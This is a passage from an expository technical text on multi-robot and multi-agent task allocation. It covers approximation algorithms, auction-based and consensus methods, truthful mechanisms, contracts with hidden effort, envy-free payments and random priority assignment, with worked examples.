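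Many robot teams have used a simpler greedy rule, which picks the pair with the highest score, removes that robot and task, and repeats. Its total score is at least half the best possible, because each choice rules out at most two pairs in the best assignment, one with the same robot and one with the same task, and neither can score higher than the chosen pair. If tasks arrive one by one and robots can't switch, the guarantee drops to a third, and no rule can guarantee more without knowing which tasks are coming. These guarantees don't hold when the goal is to minimise costs. In that case the greedy rule, like the shortcut in the opening section, has no finite approximation ratio.

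### When tasks interact

Suppose two identical robots have six jobs that take 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 hours. They can finish in 19 hours only if the jobs split into two groups with equal total times. These jobs do (3 + 7 + 9 and 5 + 6 + 8), but sixty jobs can be split in more than 500 quadrillion ways. Deciding whether an equal split exists is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. An algorithm is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

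Travel also makes assignment harder, because the distance a target adds depends on where else the robot is going. Even finding one robot's shortest route through its targets is NP-hard. If tasks need several robots, the principal must divide the robots into teams, and 20 robots can form more than a million teams. Gerkey and Matarić note that this problem also arises in scheduling airline crews, where approximate methods found good solutions to problems with hundreds of rows and columns within tens of seconds on 1990s workstations.

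A principal who can't find the optimum can sometimes still guarantee a result close to it. For example, when the machines' times are public, the algorithm from the previous section stays within twice the optimal makespan. Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos described it in *Approximation Algorithms for Scheduling Unrelated Parallel Machines*. It tries a deadline *T* and excludes any pairing of job and machine that would take longer than *T*. It then allows machines to share jobs, which gives a linear programme that a computer can solve quickly. If no schedule with sharing meets the deadline, no schedule of whole jobs can either, so the algorithm tries a later deadline. Otherwise it finds a solution with so few shared jobs that it can give each one whole to a machine that shared it, without giving any machine more than one. That job adds at most *T*, so every machine finishes by 2*T*.

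Lenstra and colleagues also proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee a ratio below 3/2 unless P = NP. According to *Diverse Schedules for Makespan Minimization on Unrelated Machines* (2026), nobody had improved on the factor of 2 for the general problem as of October 2026. If the number of machines is fixed, a fast algorithm can come within any chosen percentage of the optimum. *Learning-Augmented Approximation for Unrelated-Machines Makespan Scheduling* (2026) explains that each machine has room for only a few long jobs, so the algorithm can try every way of placing them, then schedule the short jobs as above.

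### Selling targets one at a time

Koenig and colleagues studied robots that must visit scattered targets with the least total travel. If the robots bid on every possible bundle of targets, the auctioneer can find the optimum, but 30 targets form over a billion bundles. The robots could bid on each target separately and all at once, but those bids would ignore the savings from visiting neighbouring targets together. Suppose ten targets stand in a row 1 km apart, and each has its own robot 100 km away. Separate auctions send out all ten robots, which travel 1,000 km in total. The robot closest to one end of the row could visit every target in 109 km, by travelling 100 km to that end and 9 km along the row.

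Sequential single-item auctions assign one target per round. Each robot bids the extra distance that a target would add to its shortest route through the targets it has already won. The lowest bid wins, and the robots recalculate their bids for the remaining targets. In the example above, once one robot has won a target, it can bid about 1 km for the next target along, while the others still bid about 100 km.

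The method can still make the robots travel farther than necessary. For example, robot 1 starts at kilometre 0 on a straight road, robot 2 starts at kilometre 2, and the targets are at kilometres 1 and 3. The lowest bids in the first round tie at 1 km. If robot 2 wins the target at kilometre 1, it needs 3 km to visit both targets, so it bids the extra 2 km in the second round, while robot 1 bids 3 km. Robot 2 wins again and travels 3 km, although the robots could have taken one target each and travelled 2 km in total.

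Koenig and colleagues proved that the total travel distance is at most twice the optimum if distances are the same for all robots and in both directions, and no detour is shorter than the direct way. The winning bid in each round is at most twice the shortest link between a place already in the plan and an unassigned target, because a robot could travel that link there and back. Over all rounds, these links add up to no more than the shortest set of links that joins every target to some robot. That set can't be longer than the optimal routes, which also join every target to a robot. The guarantee also holds if the robots estimate their bids quickly by inserting each new target into their existing route where it adds the least distance. These auctions have no constant-factor guarantee for other goals, such as finishing early.

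### Agreeing without an auctioneer

In a sequential auction, every robot must hear the bids. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presents the consensus-based bundle algorithm for vehicles that may be able to communicate only with their neighbours. Each robot first builds a bundle of tasks by itself. It calculates how much each task would add to its score given the tasks it has already chosen, skips any task for which it knows of a higher bid, and adds the one with the largest gain, using that gain as its bid. It repeats this until its bundle is full or no task is worth adding.

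Neighbours then exchange lists of the highest bid they know of for each task and who made it, with time stamps showing whose information is newer. A robot that has lost a task drops it and every task it added later, because it calculated those later bids assuming it would do the lost one. It then rebuilds its bundle, and the two phases alternate until nothing changes.

For example, suppose robot A scores 10 for task 1 and 8 for task 2, but task 2 adds only 6 if A is already doing task 1. Robot B scores 12 for task 1 and 5 for task 2, but task 2 adds only 4 after task 1. Both robots start by choosing both tasks, so A bids 10 and 6, and B bids 12 and 4. After they exchange bids, A gives up task 1 and also withdraws its bid of 6 for task 2, even though that bid was winning. A then bids 8 for task 2 alone and wins it, while B keeps task 1. Their total score is 20, the best possible.

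If no task adds more to a robot's score as the robot's bundle grows, the robots end up with the assignment that a central greedy rule would choose, and the total score is at least half the optimum. Scores that simply subtract the distance travelled violate this condition. Suppose two targets are each worth 12 minus the kilometres travelled to reach them, and both lie 10 km from a robot but 1 km from each other. The first adds 2 to the robot's score, and the second then adds 11. When the condition fails, robots may keep outbidding each other and never settle on an assignment. Choi and colleagues used rewards that shrink the later a vehicle arrives, which satisfy the condition because a longer route delays later visits.

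The network must also be connected. If the network doesn't change, the number of message rounds the robots need to reach agreement is at most the number of tasks times the largest number of relays between any two robots. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes a version that sends messages only when certain events occur, which cut communication by 52% with equally good assignments.

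Lott and Honary (2026) compared several such methods in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*. In one simulation, four robots had to agree on a complete plan for visiting targets on a 19-by-19 grid before they moved. One method copies each robot until there are enough for all the targets, then runs the Hungarian algorithm. In joint planning, each robot predicts its neighbours' plans. The performance impact method trades targets between robots according to how much each target lengthens a route. A genetic search repeatedly recombines and alters whole team plans to minimise either the longest route or total travel.

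| Method | Computing time, 10 targets | Computing time, 50 targets | Longest route, 10 targets | Total travel, 10 targets | Stable plans in 100 trials with half the messages lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian with copies | 0.005 s | 0.15 s | 22.5 | 70 | 100 |
| Joint planning | 0.05 s | 2.9 s | 40 | 51.5 | 100 |
| Bundle algorithm | 0.09 s | 310 s | 40 | 61.5 | 9 |
| Performance impact | 0.17 s | 61 s | 48 | 56 | 3 |
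| Genetic search | 1.3 s | 16 s | 21 | 50 | 4 |

The times and distances are medians, with distances in grid steps, and the first four columns assume perfect communication. The Hungarian method nearly matches the best result for the longest route and takes a tiny fraction of the genetic search's time. But it assigns targets without considering the distances between them, and its total travel is the highest. The bundle algorithm's bids were based on travel distances, so its guarantee of half the optimum didn't apply. Lott and Honary didn't include an exact solver, so their results rank the methods but don't show how far each falls short of the optimum.

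The bundle algorithm did much better when the robots planned only two targets ahead and updated their plans as they moved. With 50 targets, this version needed only 0.26 seconds of computing for the whole mission. With ten targets and unreliable communication, its longest route averaged 26.9 steps, compared with 24.5 for the genetic search.

### When owners try to fix the algorithm

Suppose the robots belong to different companies, and only the owners know their travel costs. If the principal uses Groves payments but assigns targets with a shortcut, an owner can gain by lying to correct the assignment, as Ana did in the opening section. For example, robot A is 10 km from target 1 and 11 km from target 2, while robot B is 11 km from target 1 and 10 km from target 2. The targets are 1 km apart, so either robot could visit both in 11 km. The owners report their costs for each target and for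 the pair, but the shortcut gives each target to whoever reports the lower cost for that target alone.

If both owners are honest, each robot visits its nearer target. A's owner ends up with its constant minus the total cost of 20. If it instead claims that target 2 would cost only 9, A wins both targets and B stays idle. A's owner then ends up with its constant minus 11, so the lie earns it 9. B's owner can gain just as much by claiming a cost of 9 for target 1. The total distance the robots travel depends on who lies:

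| | A's owner is honest | A's owner reports 9 for target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B's owner is honest | 20 km | 11 km |
| B's owner reports 9 for target 1 | 11 km | 22 km |

If both owners lie, the robots swap targets and travel 22 km, twice the optimum and more than if both had been honest. With two targets, the principal could compare all the assignments, but with fifty it may need a shortcut.

Nisan and Ronen suggested letting owners propose corrections openly. In their second-chance mechanism, each owner reports its costs and may also submit an appeal, a small program that suggests other inputs for the algorithm. A's owner could report honestly and ask the principal to try the auction again with a cost of 9 for target 2, and B's owner could do the same for target 1. The principal runs the auction on the original reports and on each appeal separately, so the two corrections no longer clash.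 It then compares the results using the original reports and picks the one with the lowest cost, here 11 km.

Under this mechanism, an owner who knows of a useful lie does better to report honestly and put the lie in its appeal. This guarantee is weaker than full truthfulness, because an owner who could predict the others' appeals might still gain by misreporting. The principal must also rerun the algorithm for every appeal.

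### Optimising over a shorter list

The principal can restore full truthfulness by considering fewer assignments. The proof for Groves payments requires only that the principal find the cheapest assignment among those it is willing to consider. It can therefore draw up a short list before seeing the reports and search that list exactly. Each owner then wants the cheapest assignment on the list, and honest reporting leads the principal to it. Computer scientists call such a mechanism maximal-in-range.

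For the two robots, the list might contain only the assignments in which one robot visits every target. The principal then finds the 11 km solution. But if the targets are 99 km apart and each robot stands 1 km beyond its own target, a single robot has to travel 100 km, while the two together could travel a total of 2 km. A list of assignments with one target per robot includes this better solution, and the Hungarian algorithm can search the list. However, that list leads to 20 km of travel when the targets are close together. Combining the two lists solves both examples. In general, a longer list allows better results but takes more computing, as *Single Parameter Combinatorial Auctions with Partially Public Valuations* (2010) explains.

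Most approximation algorithms don't search any fixed list exactly. On the straight road, the sequential auction missed the assignment with one target per robot, but it would have chosen that assignment if the robots had been in slightly different places. The auction can therefore produce this assignment, yet it fails to do so when the assignment is the best of its possible results. A principal can't make such an algorithm truthful just by adding Groves payments.

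When the aim is to minimise costs, and these can be arbitrarily high, choosing from a shorter list of assignments can give an arbitrarily bad result. An assignment left off the list may have low costs while every other assignment has enormous ones. Nisan and Ronen use the same idea to prove that suboptimal truthful mechanisms of this type can be arbitrarily far from the optimum.

A principal who sells items and wants to maximise their total value to the bidders can give everything to the bidder who values the whole collection most. With *k* bidders, this achieves at least 1/*k* of the best total value. *Amplified Hardness of Approximation for VCG-Based Mechanisms* (2009) proves that, for a broad class of hard auction problems with a fixed number of bidders, no fast maximal-in-range mechanism can guarantee a larger share, under standard assumptions about computational complexity.

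## Contractors who may fail or shirk

The mechanisms described so far assume that an agent completes every task it takes on. In *Fault tolerant mechanism design*, Porter and colleagues studied agents who may try hard and still fail, and whose costs and chances of success are both private.

VCG stops working in this setting. Suppose a completed task is worth 210 to the principal, and three contractors could attempt it:

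| Contractor | Cost | Chance of success | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50% | 75 |
| B | 100 | 100% | 110 |
| C | 60 | 90% | 129 |

C should get the task. Under VCG, the winner receives the expected value of its work, calculated from its own report, minus the welfare possible without the winner. If C reports honestly, it receives 189 − 110 = 79 and keeps 19 after its cost. If it claims to be certain of success, it receives 210 − 110 = 100 and keeps 40.

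A gains even more from the same lie. It appears to offer welfare of 180, so it wins, receives 210 − 129 = 81 and keeps 51, even though it fails half the time. True expected welfare falls from 129 to 75. The proof for Groves payments doesn't cover this case, because an agent's payment now includes a benefit to the principal that depends on the agent's own ability. The agent can inflate that benefit by reporting a higher chance of success.

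### Paying for completed work

Porter and colleagues base the payment on the actual result instead of the claimed probability. The winner receives the full 210 if it completes the task and nothing if it fails. Either way, it pays the principal an amount equal to the welfare that was possible without it. Before its cost of 60, C therefore gains 100 if it succeeds and loses 110 if it fails, so its expected profit is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 110 − 60 = 19. If A wins by claiming to be certain of success, it collects 210 only half the time but always pays 129 and spends 30, so it loses 54 on average.

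In effect, C buys the project for 110 and keeps whatever the project yields. The principal ends up with 110 whether or not C succeeds. C also has a good reason to try, since shirking would save it 60 but cost it an expected 189.

This mechanism is truthful and maximises expected welfare, and neither the agents nor the principal loses on average by taking part. The same holds for several tasks if the value of each doesn't depend on the others, because the principal can then run the mechanism separately for each task.

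However, C bears all the risk. If it fails, it loses the 110 it owes and the 60 it spent, a total of 170. The principal could protect agents by adding a constant to their payments that covers their highest possible cost, but Porter and colleagues considered such payments unacceptably high. They knew of no good way to limit the agents' risk.

### When tasks depend on one another

Suppose the principal values two tasks at 3 if both are done and at 0 otherwise. One contractor can do only the first task, and another can do only the second. Both always succeed, and each has a cost of either 0 or 2.

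Doing both tasks is worth 3 to the principal. If the first contractor's cost is 2 and the second's is 0, doing both yields a welfare of 1, so a principal who maximises welfare must hire both and pay the first at least 2. If the first contractor's cost is 0, it could claim 2, so a truthful mechanism must still pay it at least 2. The same applies to the second contractor. When both costs are 0, the principal therefore pays at least 4, which is more than the work is worth.

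Therefore, no truthful mechanism can always maximise welfare, satisfy the agents' participation constraints and protect the principal from an expected loss. Payment on completion is still truthful, maximises welfare and satisfies the participation constraints, but in this example it pays each contractor 3, so the principal loses 3.

Further problems arise when one contractor can start only after another has finished. In an example from Porter and colleagues, the principal gains 20 if a parcel arrives. Contractor F owns a direct route, which works 10% of the time, and the first leg of a longer route. Contractor G owns the second leg. Each leg works half the time, and each attempt costs 1. The longer route has an expected welfare of 0.25 × 20 − 1 − 0.5 = 3.5, compared with 1 for the direct route.

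Now suppose F's leg never works, but F claims that it works half the time. If G reports honestly, the principal chooses the longer route, the parcel never reaches G, and G still owes the principal 2. G would do better to claim that its own leg never works, because the principal would then use the direct route. G's best report therefore depends on whether F lied. Porter and colleagues proved that when tasks depend on each other in this way and their values also interact, no truthful mechanism can both maximise welfare and satisfy the participation constraints.

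A weaker guarantee is still possible if payments depend on what all the agents actually complete. Each agent then does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others' types, as long as the others report honestly too. If the principal can verify costs afterwards, a version of the compensation-and-bonus mechanism also protects the principal from an expected loss.

### Hidden effort and the cost-to-success ratio

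Many contractors would refuse a deal that leaves them owing money after a failure. *Matching Tasks to Agents* (Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi, 2026) studies a principal who can pay for success but cannot charge for failure. The winning contractor decides in private whether to work. If it shirks, it incurs no cost and always fails. The principal knows how likely each type of contractor is and wants to maximise its profit, which is the value of the completed work minus what it pays.

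Let a completed task be worth 1. A contractor with cost *c* and success probability *p* will work for a success payment *w* only if *pw* is at least *c*, so *w* must be at least *c*/*p*. This minimum is 0.40 for a contractor with a cost of 0.2 and a success probability of 0.5, but only 0.33 for one with a cost of 0.3 and a success probability of 0.9. The second contractor spends more on each attempt but will work for a smaller success payment.

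The ratio also determines which report is best. If a report wins the task with probability *x* and brings a success payment *w*, a contractor who works can expect

*x*(*pw* − *c*) = *p* × *x*(*w* − *c*/*p*).

The *p* in front scales the payoff from every report equally, so it doesn't affect which report is best. Two contractors with the same ratio have the same incentives, even if one is twice as likely to succeed. The principal can put the types in a single order, as with machines that differ only in speed. A contractor with a lower ratio must be at least as likely to win the task as one with a higher ratio.

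### The best mechanism for one task

The principal still cares about *p* itself, because its expected profit from hiring a contractor is *p*(1 − *w*). It also has to consider how hiring one type affects the pay of others. If it is willing to hire contractors with a ratio of 0.40, those with a ratio of 0.33 can pose as them to get the higher payment.

Bollini and colleagues subtract this extra pay from the profit that each type offers. For a type with ratio *v* that occurs with probability *q*, the adjusted profit is

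*p*(1 − *v*) − (*v* − *v′*) × *S*/*q*.

Here *v′* is the next lower ratio. *S* is the sum, over all types earlier in the order, of each type's probability times its chance of success.

Suppose each of two contractors is equally likely to be reliable, with a cost of 0.3 and a success probability of 0.9, or unreliable, with a cost of 0.2 and a success probability of 0.5. A reliable contractor's adjusted profit is 0.9 × 0.67 = 0.60. An unreliable contractor's is 0.5 × 0.60 − 0.067 × 0.45/0.5 = 0.30 − 0.06 = 0.24.

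The principal hires the contractor with the highest adjusted profit, or nobody if no adjusted profit is positive. On success, it pays the highest ratio the winner could have reported and still won. If the first contractor wins ties, the results are:

| First contractor | Second contractor | Winner | Payment on success | Principal's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Reliable | First | 0.33 | 0.60 |
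| Reliable | Unreliable | First | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Unreliable | Reliable | Second | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Unreliable | Unreliable | First | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The average profit is 0.51. If the principal knew the types, it could pay 0.33 in the second case too, which would raise the average to 0.525.

Sometimes a type with a higher ratio has a higher adjusted profit, perhaps because it is much more likely to succeed. Hiring by adjusted profit would then break the rule that types with lower ratios win at least as often, so the principal first smooths the adjusted profits so that they never rise with the ratio. Myerson developed this technique, called ironing, for auctions.

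The resulting mechanism is truthful, and Bollini and colleagues proved that the principal can't earn more by using a lottery or by requiring only Bayesian incentive compatibility. A computer can find the winner and the payment quickly, without going through every combination of types.

### How much profit private types can cost

With *N* contractors and *K* possible types for each, a very simple mechanism always earns the principal at least 1/(*NK*) of what it would earn if it knew the types. For each contractor and type, the principal multiplies the probability of that type by the profit from hiring it at the lowest payment it accepts. The principal then picks the contractor and type with the highest result and offers that contractor the lowest payment that type accepts, ignoring everyone else. The full-information profit is at most the sum of all *NK* results, so the highest result is at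 least 1/(*NK*) of that profit.

Bollini and colleagues also constructed a case in which no mechanism does much better. Each contractor is usually of a type that costs nothing but hardly ever succeeds. Otherwise, it is certain to succeed at a cost of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, with each cost twice as likely as the one before.

If the principal knew the types, each of these costs would add the same amount to its expected profit, because the profit margin halves as the probability doubles. A principal who doesn't know the types and has one contractor must choose a single payment. Raising it from 1/2 to 3/4 doubles the expected number of successes but halves the margin on each, so the profit stays the same and the additional types add nothing to it. Additional contractors add almost nothing either, whereas a principal who knew the types could pick out the rare contractor who is certain to succeed.

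With ten contractors and five types each, the simple mechanism guarantees 2% of the full-information profit. In the constructed case, no mechanism earns more than 16% of that profit. In the earlier example with two contractors, each either reliable or unreliable, the principal loses only about 3% of it.

### Why two tasks may have no best mechanism

With more than one task, a contractor has a separate ratio for each, and the order of the types can differ from task to task. The method for a single task then no longer applies, and a best mechanism may not exist.

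Bollini and colleagues prove this with two contractors and two tasks. Each contractor can take one task, and each completed task is worth 1. A contractor is skilled with probability 99% and otherwise unskilled.

| | Cost of task 1 | Success at task 1 | Cost of task 2 | Success at task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.25 | 100% | 1 | 0% |
| Unskilled | 0.01 | 10% | 0.20 | 10% |

Task 2 is not worth doing, since an attempt costs at least 0.20 and yields at most 0.10 on average. If the principal ignores task 2, its best option is to always give task 1 to the same contractor and pay 0.25 for success, for an expected profit of 0.743. The principal would prefer to switch to the other contractor whenever the first is unskilled, but an unskilled contractor can expect to gain 0.1 × 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.015 by posing as skilled.

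The principal can use task 2 to encourage contractors to report their skill honestly. It gives a contractor who admits to being unskilled a small chance *ε* of getting task 2, with a success payment of 2 + 0.15/*ε*. This is worth 0.015 to the contractor on average, the same as falsely claiming to be skilled. A skilled contractor can't complete task 2, so it gains nothing from the offer. The principal can then give task 1 only to skilled contractors, which raises its expected profit to almost 0.750.

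A smaller *ε* always gives a slightly higher profit because it means less wasted work on task 2. But at *ε* = 0 the unskilled contractor gets nothing for being honest. More generally, the principal can improve any mechanism that uses task 2 by halving the chance of assigning it and raising the payment from *L* to 2*L* − 2. The contractor's expected gain stays the same, and the principal avoids half of the wasted work. Mechanisms that never use task 2 earn at most 0.743, and some that use it earn more, so no mechanism is optimal.

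The principal loses very little by stopping at *ε* = 0.1, where the payment is 3.5 and the profit is about 0.0001 below the limit. With *ε* = 0.001, the payment rises to 152, and an unskilled contractor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of earning it. A cautious contractor might prefer to lie and take the small gain from task 1.

For a fixed number of contractors, a linear programme can quickly find a Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism that comes within any chosen percentage of the limit. The programme caps payments and sets the probability of each assignment for every combination of types. Ten contractors with five types each have almost ten million combinations, so the method is practical only for small groups.

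### Envy-free contracts

Contractors may also compare their deals. *Algorithmic Fair Contracts* (Castiglioni, Chen and Li, 2025) studies a principal who sets a success payment for each task and must keep the assignment envy-free, meaning that no agent would prefer another's task at its payment. The principal still cannot observe effort but knows every agent's costs and success probabilities, so any loss relative to the best contracts without the fairness requirement comes from that requirement alone.

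If every task is worth doing for at least one agent, envy-free contracts always exist. When each completed task is worth 1, the principal can give each task to the agent with the lowest ratio and set the payment equal to that ratio. No agent then gains from any task, so none has a reason to envy another.

However, the agent with the lowest ratio may hardly ever succeed. Suppose one agent completes a task 1% of the time at a cost of 0.001, and another completes it half the time at a cost of 0.25. Their ratios are 0.1 and 0.5. The second agent won't work for less than 0.5, but at that payment the first agent would gain 0.004 from the task and would envy the second. The task therefore has to go to the first agent, so expected welfare falls from 0.25 to 0.009, and the principal's profit falls by the same amount. If the first agent's cost and success probability were even smaller, the loss could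 approach 100%.

The principal can avoid most of this loss by compensating the agent who misses out. Castiglioni, Chen and Li (2026), in *Strict Fairness at What Cost?*, allow the principal to add a subsidy for each agent. In this example, it could offer the second agent 0.51 for success and give the first agent 0.0041 for doing nothing. Neither agent would want to swap, and the principal would keep about 0.241. With two agents, subsidies always let the principal keep at least a ninth of the profit it could make without the fairness requirement. The guarantee weakens very quickly as the number of agents *n* grows, because the worst-case loss factor is roughly *n* to the power *n*.

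Even when good envy-free contracts exist, they can be hard to find. In *Welfare in Envy-free Contracts*, Chen, Chen and Yamashita (2026) looked for those with the highest welfare, allowing the principal to leave tasks undone. If each agent takes at most one task and envy is allowed, the Hungarian algorithm solves the problem. When contracts must be envy-free, one assignment can force others. In one of their examples, the first agent needs a payment of at least 0.5 for task 1. The second agent would gain 0.15 by doing task 1 for that payment, so to prevent envy the principal must give the second agent task 2 and pay at least 0.25 for it. That payment may make a third agent envious, and so on.

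The difficulty depends on how many tasks interest each agent, meaning tasks whose expected value exceeds the agent's cost. If no agent is interested in more than two, an envious agent has only one other task it can take. Chen and colleagues trace the assignments that each choice forces, record which choices conflict, and find the set of compatible choices with the highest welfare. This search is NP-hard in general, but the conflicts here have a structure that allows a fast algorithm. An AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, developed the proof that the conflicts always have this structure.

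The problem becomes NP-hard when each agent is interested in three tasks. If agents can take several tasks and be interested in any number, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best envy-free welfare unless P = NP.

These difficulties disappear if each agent takes at most one task, all agents are equally likely to succeed at every task, and all tasks are worth the same. The principal can then find the assignment with the highest welfare and set payments that make it envy-free, as in the opening example with Ana, Ben and Cai. Fairness therefore doesn't reduce welfare, even if the agents' costs differ widely.

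## Choosing tasks in turn without payments

A principal who can't pay agents can still let them choose their tasks. Under random priority, agents choose in a random order, each taking their favorite remaining task. Connor, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Random Serial Dictatorship is √2-Envy-Free*, list this method among the most common ways to assign dormitory rooms to students.

For Ana, Ben and Cai from the opening section, the six possible orders lead to these assignments:

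| Order | Ana | Ben | Cai | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cai | X | Z | Y | 14 |
| Ana, Cai, Ben | X | Z | Y | 14 |
| Ben, Ana, Cai | Y | X | Z | 15 |
| Ben, Cai, Ana | Z | X | Y | 17 |
| Cai, Ana, Ben | X | Z | Y | 14 |
| Cai, Ben, Ana | Z | X | Y | 17 |

The mean is 15.17, about 8% above the optimum of 14. A lottery that gave every agent the same chance of every task would average 17.33.

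Half of these orders reach the optimum, and Filos-Ratsikas, Frederiksen and Zhang (2014), in *Social welfare in one-sided matchings*, prove that at least one order always does. If nobody had their favourite task in the optimal assignment, we could go from any agent to whoever holds that agent's favourite, and repeat this until we returned to someone already visited. The agents in that loop could then pass their tasks round so that each got its favourite, so the assignment would not have been optimal. At least one agent must therefore have its favourite and can choose first, and the same argument applies to the agents and tasks that remain. This shows that an optimal order exists, but the principal doesn't know which one it is.

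Random priority is truthful because Ben's report affects neither his place in the order nor the choices of the agents before him. When his turn comes, the remaining tasks are fixed, so he can only lose by taking one he likes less. If the agents choose in person, the mechanism is also obviously strategy-proof, meaning the worst outcome of following the recommended strategy is at least as good as the best outcome of departing from it. Ben sees which tasks are left and takes his favorite, without thinking about anyone else. If he has to submit a ranking in advance, ranking the tasks honestly is still his best strategy, but he needs a short argument to see why.

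An agent can prefer another agent's chances of getting each task to its own, even though every agent has the same chance of every place in the order. Connor and colleagues note that the opposite claim used to appear in both ChatGPT's answers and Wikipedia. Suppose one agent likes task *a* slightly more than *b*, a second likes *b* slightly more than *a*, and neither wants *c*. A third wants *a* most, then *c*, and doesn't want *b*. The first agent gets *a* or *b* in four of the six orders, while the second gets *b* in five. The first agent therefore values the second's chances about 1.25 times as highly as its own. Copying the second agent's ranking wouldn't help, because the two would then compete for *b*. Connor and colleagues proved that this ratio can never exceed √2, or about 1.41.

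### How much welfare a random order can lose

Researchers usually measure the loss by putting every agent's benefits on the same scale, with 1 for its favourite task and 0 for its least favourite. Some such scale is necessary because, as Bhalgat, Chakrabarty and Khanna (2011) point out in *Social Welfare in One-sided Matching Markets without Money*, one agent might otherwise value one task more than everyone else values everything, and a random order would probably give that task to someone else.

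Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved that with *n* agents and *n* tasks, random priority always achieves at least a share of order 1/√*n* of the optimal welfare. No mechanism that is truthful in expectation can guarantee a share of a higher order. Both results also hold if each agent's benefits add up to 1 instead.

For example, suppose 100 agents all rank 100 tasks in the same order. Ten flexible agents value each of the top ten tasks at almost 1 and the rest at almost 0. The other 90 value only the top task. Giving the top ten tasks to the flexible agents yields a welfare of about 10. Under random priority, the first ten agents to choose take those tasks. The first gets a benefit of about 1 whether flexible or not, and each of the next nine has a one in ten chance of being flexible, so the expected welfare is about 1.9. With 10,000 agents, 100 of them flexible and valuing the top 100 tasks,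 random priority yields about 1.99 out of a possible 100. Any mechanism that uses only rankings and treats agents alike has the same problem, since all the rankings are identical.

The loss can't get much worse than this. Because random priority ignores how strongly agents feel, the worst cases are those in which every benefit is close to 0 or 1. Suppose the optimal assignment gives *k* agents a task worth about 1. Each turn reduces the number of these agents still waiting with their task available by at most two, because one may choose and another may lose their task to the chooser. After *l* turns, at least *k* − 2*l* of them remain, so the next agent is one of them with probability at least (*k* − 2*l*)/*n*. Adding this up over the first *k*/2 turns gives an expected welfare of at least about *k*²/(4*n*), or *k*/(4*n*) of the optimum. If *k* is at least √*n*, that share is at least 1/(4√*n*).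 If *k* is smaller, the first agent's benefit of 1 is more than 1/√*n* of the optimum.

If a mechanism asked agents for numbers to find the flexible ones, everyone else would want to pass as flexible. A simplified version of the proof has 10,000 agents, of whom 100 are specialists. Each specialist values its own task at 1 and the other specialists' tasks at 0.01. The 9,900 ordinary agents value one popular task at 1 and each specialist task at 0.01. The optimal welfare is 101. Suppose one specialist were actually an ordinary agent. If it said so, it would share the same lottery with 9,900 others, and because all the tasks together are worth 2 to it, it could expect about 0.0002. If it posed as the specialist, it would get the specialist's task with some probability *p*, worth at least 0.01*p*. Truthfulness therefore requires *p* to be at most about 2%. The specialists then add about 2 to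 welfare, and everything else adds at most 2 more, so a truthful mechanism achieves at most about 4 out of 101.

These are worst cases. With three agents, random priority always achieves at least two thirds of the optimum, and no mechanism that uses only rankings can guarantee more. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues found a truthful mechanism that guarantees 69.9% for three agents. It also draws a random order, but the first agent receives a lottery whose odds depend on how much it says it values its second choice. Large groups also do better if benefits fall evenly down each ranking. With 100 tasks, for example, the first choice would be worth 1, the second 0.99 and so on. The tenth agent to choose gets its tenth choice or better, because only nine tasks have been taken. Any order therefore achieves at least half the optimum, and Bhalgat and colleagues proved that a random order achieves at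 least 52.6%.

### Costs instead of benefits

The guarantee disappears when the aim is to minimise costs. Suppose two agents must share out two tasks:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Dan | 1 | 1.01 |
| Eve | 1 | 1,000 |

If Eve chooses first, the total is 2.01. If Dan chooses first, he takes X to save 0.01, and the total is 1,001. The mean is about 250 times the optimum, and this ratio grows without limit as Eve's cost for Y rises. Rescaling each agent's costs to run from 0 to 1 doesn't help in general, because the optimal total can be close to zero, and one unlucky agent's cost can then make the actual total many times larger.

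There is some guarantee again if the costs are distances. Eve could reach Y by going to X, then to Dan, then to Y, so her distance to Y would be at most 1 + 1 + 1.01 = 3.01. But small detours can still add up from one agent to the next. Charikar, Haqi and colleagues (2026), in *Sublinear Metric Distortion for Matching*, describe four agents at kilometres 1, 2, 4 and 8 of a straight road, with tasks at 2, 4, 8 and just left of 0. In the optimum, the first agent goes to 0 and the others stay where they are, for a total of 1 km. If the agents choose from left to right, the first takes the task at 2, which is slightly closer. The second then has to go to 4, the third to 8, and the fourth back to 0, for a total of 15 km. With *n* agents, the total is 2ⁿ − 1.

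A random order averages only 3 km here, because the chain breaks as soon as an agent chooses before its left-hand neighbour. But Charikar and colleagues proved that, on harder instances, random priority's ratio to the optimum grows almost in proportion to *n*. They also found the first mechanism whose ratio is guaranteed to grow more slowly, at about *n* to the power 0.79. Their lower bound on the ratio for mechanisms that are truthful in expectation grows more slowly than any power of *n*, so a truthful mechanism far better than random priority may still exist.

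More information or more capacity also helps. According to *Metric Facility Assignment with Partial Information* (2026), algorithms that receive honest rankings can stay within three times the optimum if all agents and tasks lie on a line, or if the principal knows the distances between the task locations. *Truthful Facility Assignment with Resource Augmentation* (2016) gives a guarantee that doesn't assume honesty, for locations that can each take several agents. If the principal multiplies every location's capacity by *g*, where *g* is at least 3, letting agents choose in a fixed order stays within *g*/(*g* − 2) times the optimum for the original capacities. The factor is 3 with triple the capacity and 1.25 with ten times the capacity.

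### Dividing the chances more carefully

Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin's probabilistic serial mechanism also uses only rankings, but it directly divides up the chances of getting each task. It works as if each task were a cake and all the agents ate at the same speed for one hour, each always eating from its favourite unfinished cake. The share of a cake that an agent eats is its probability of getting that task.

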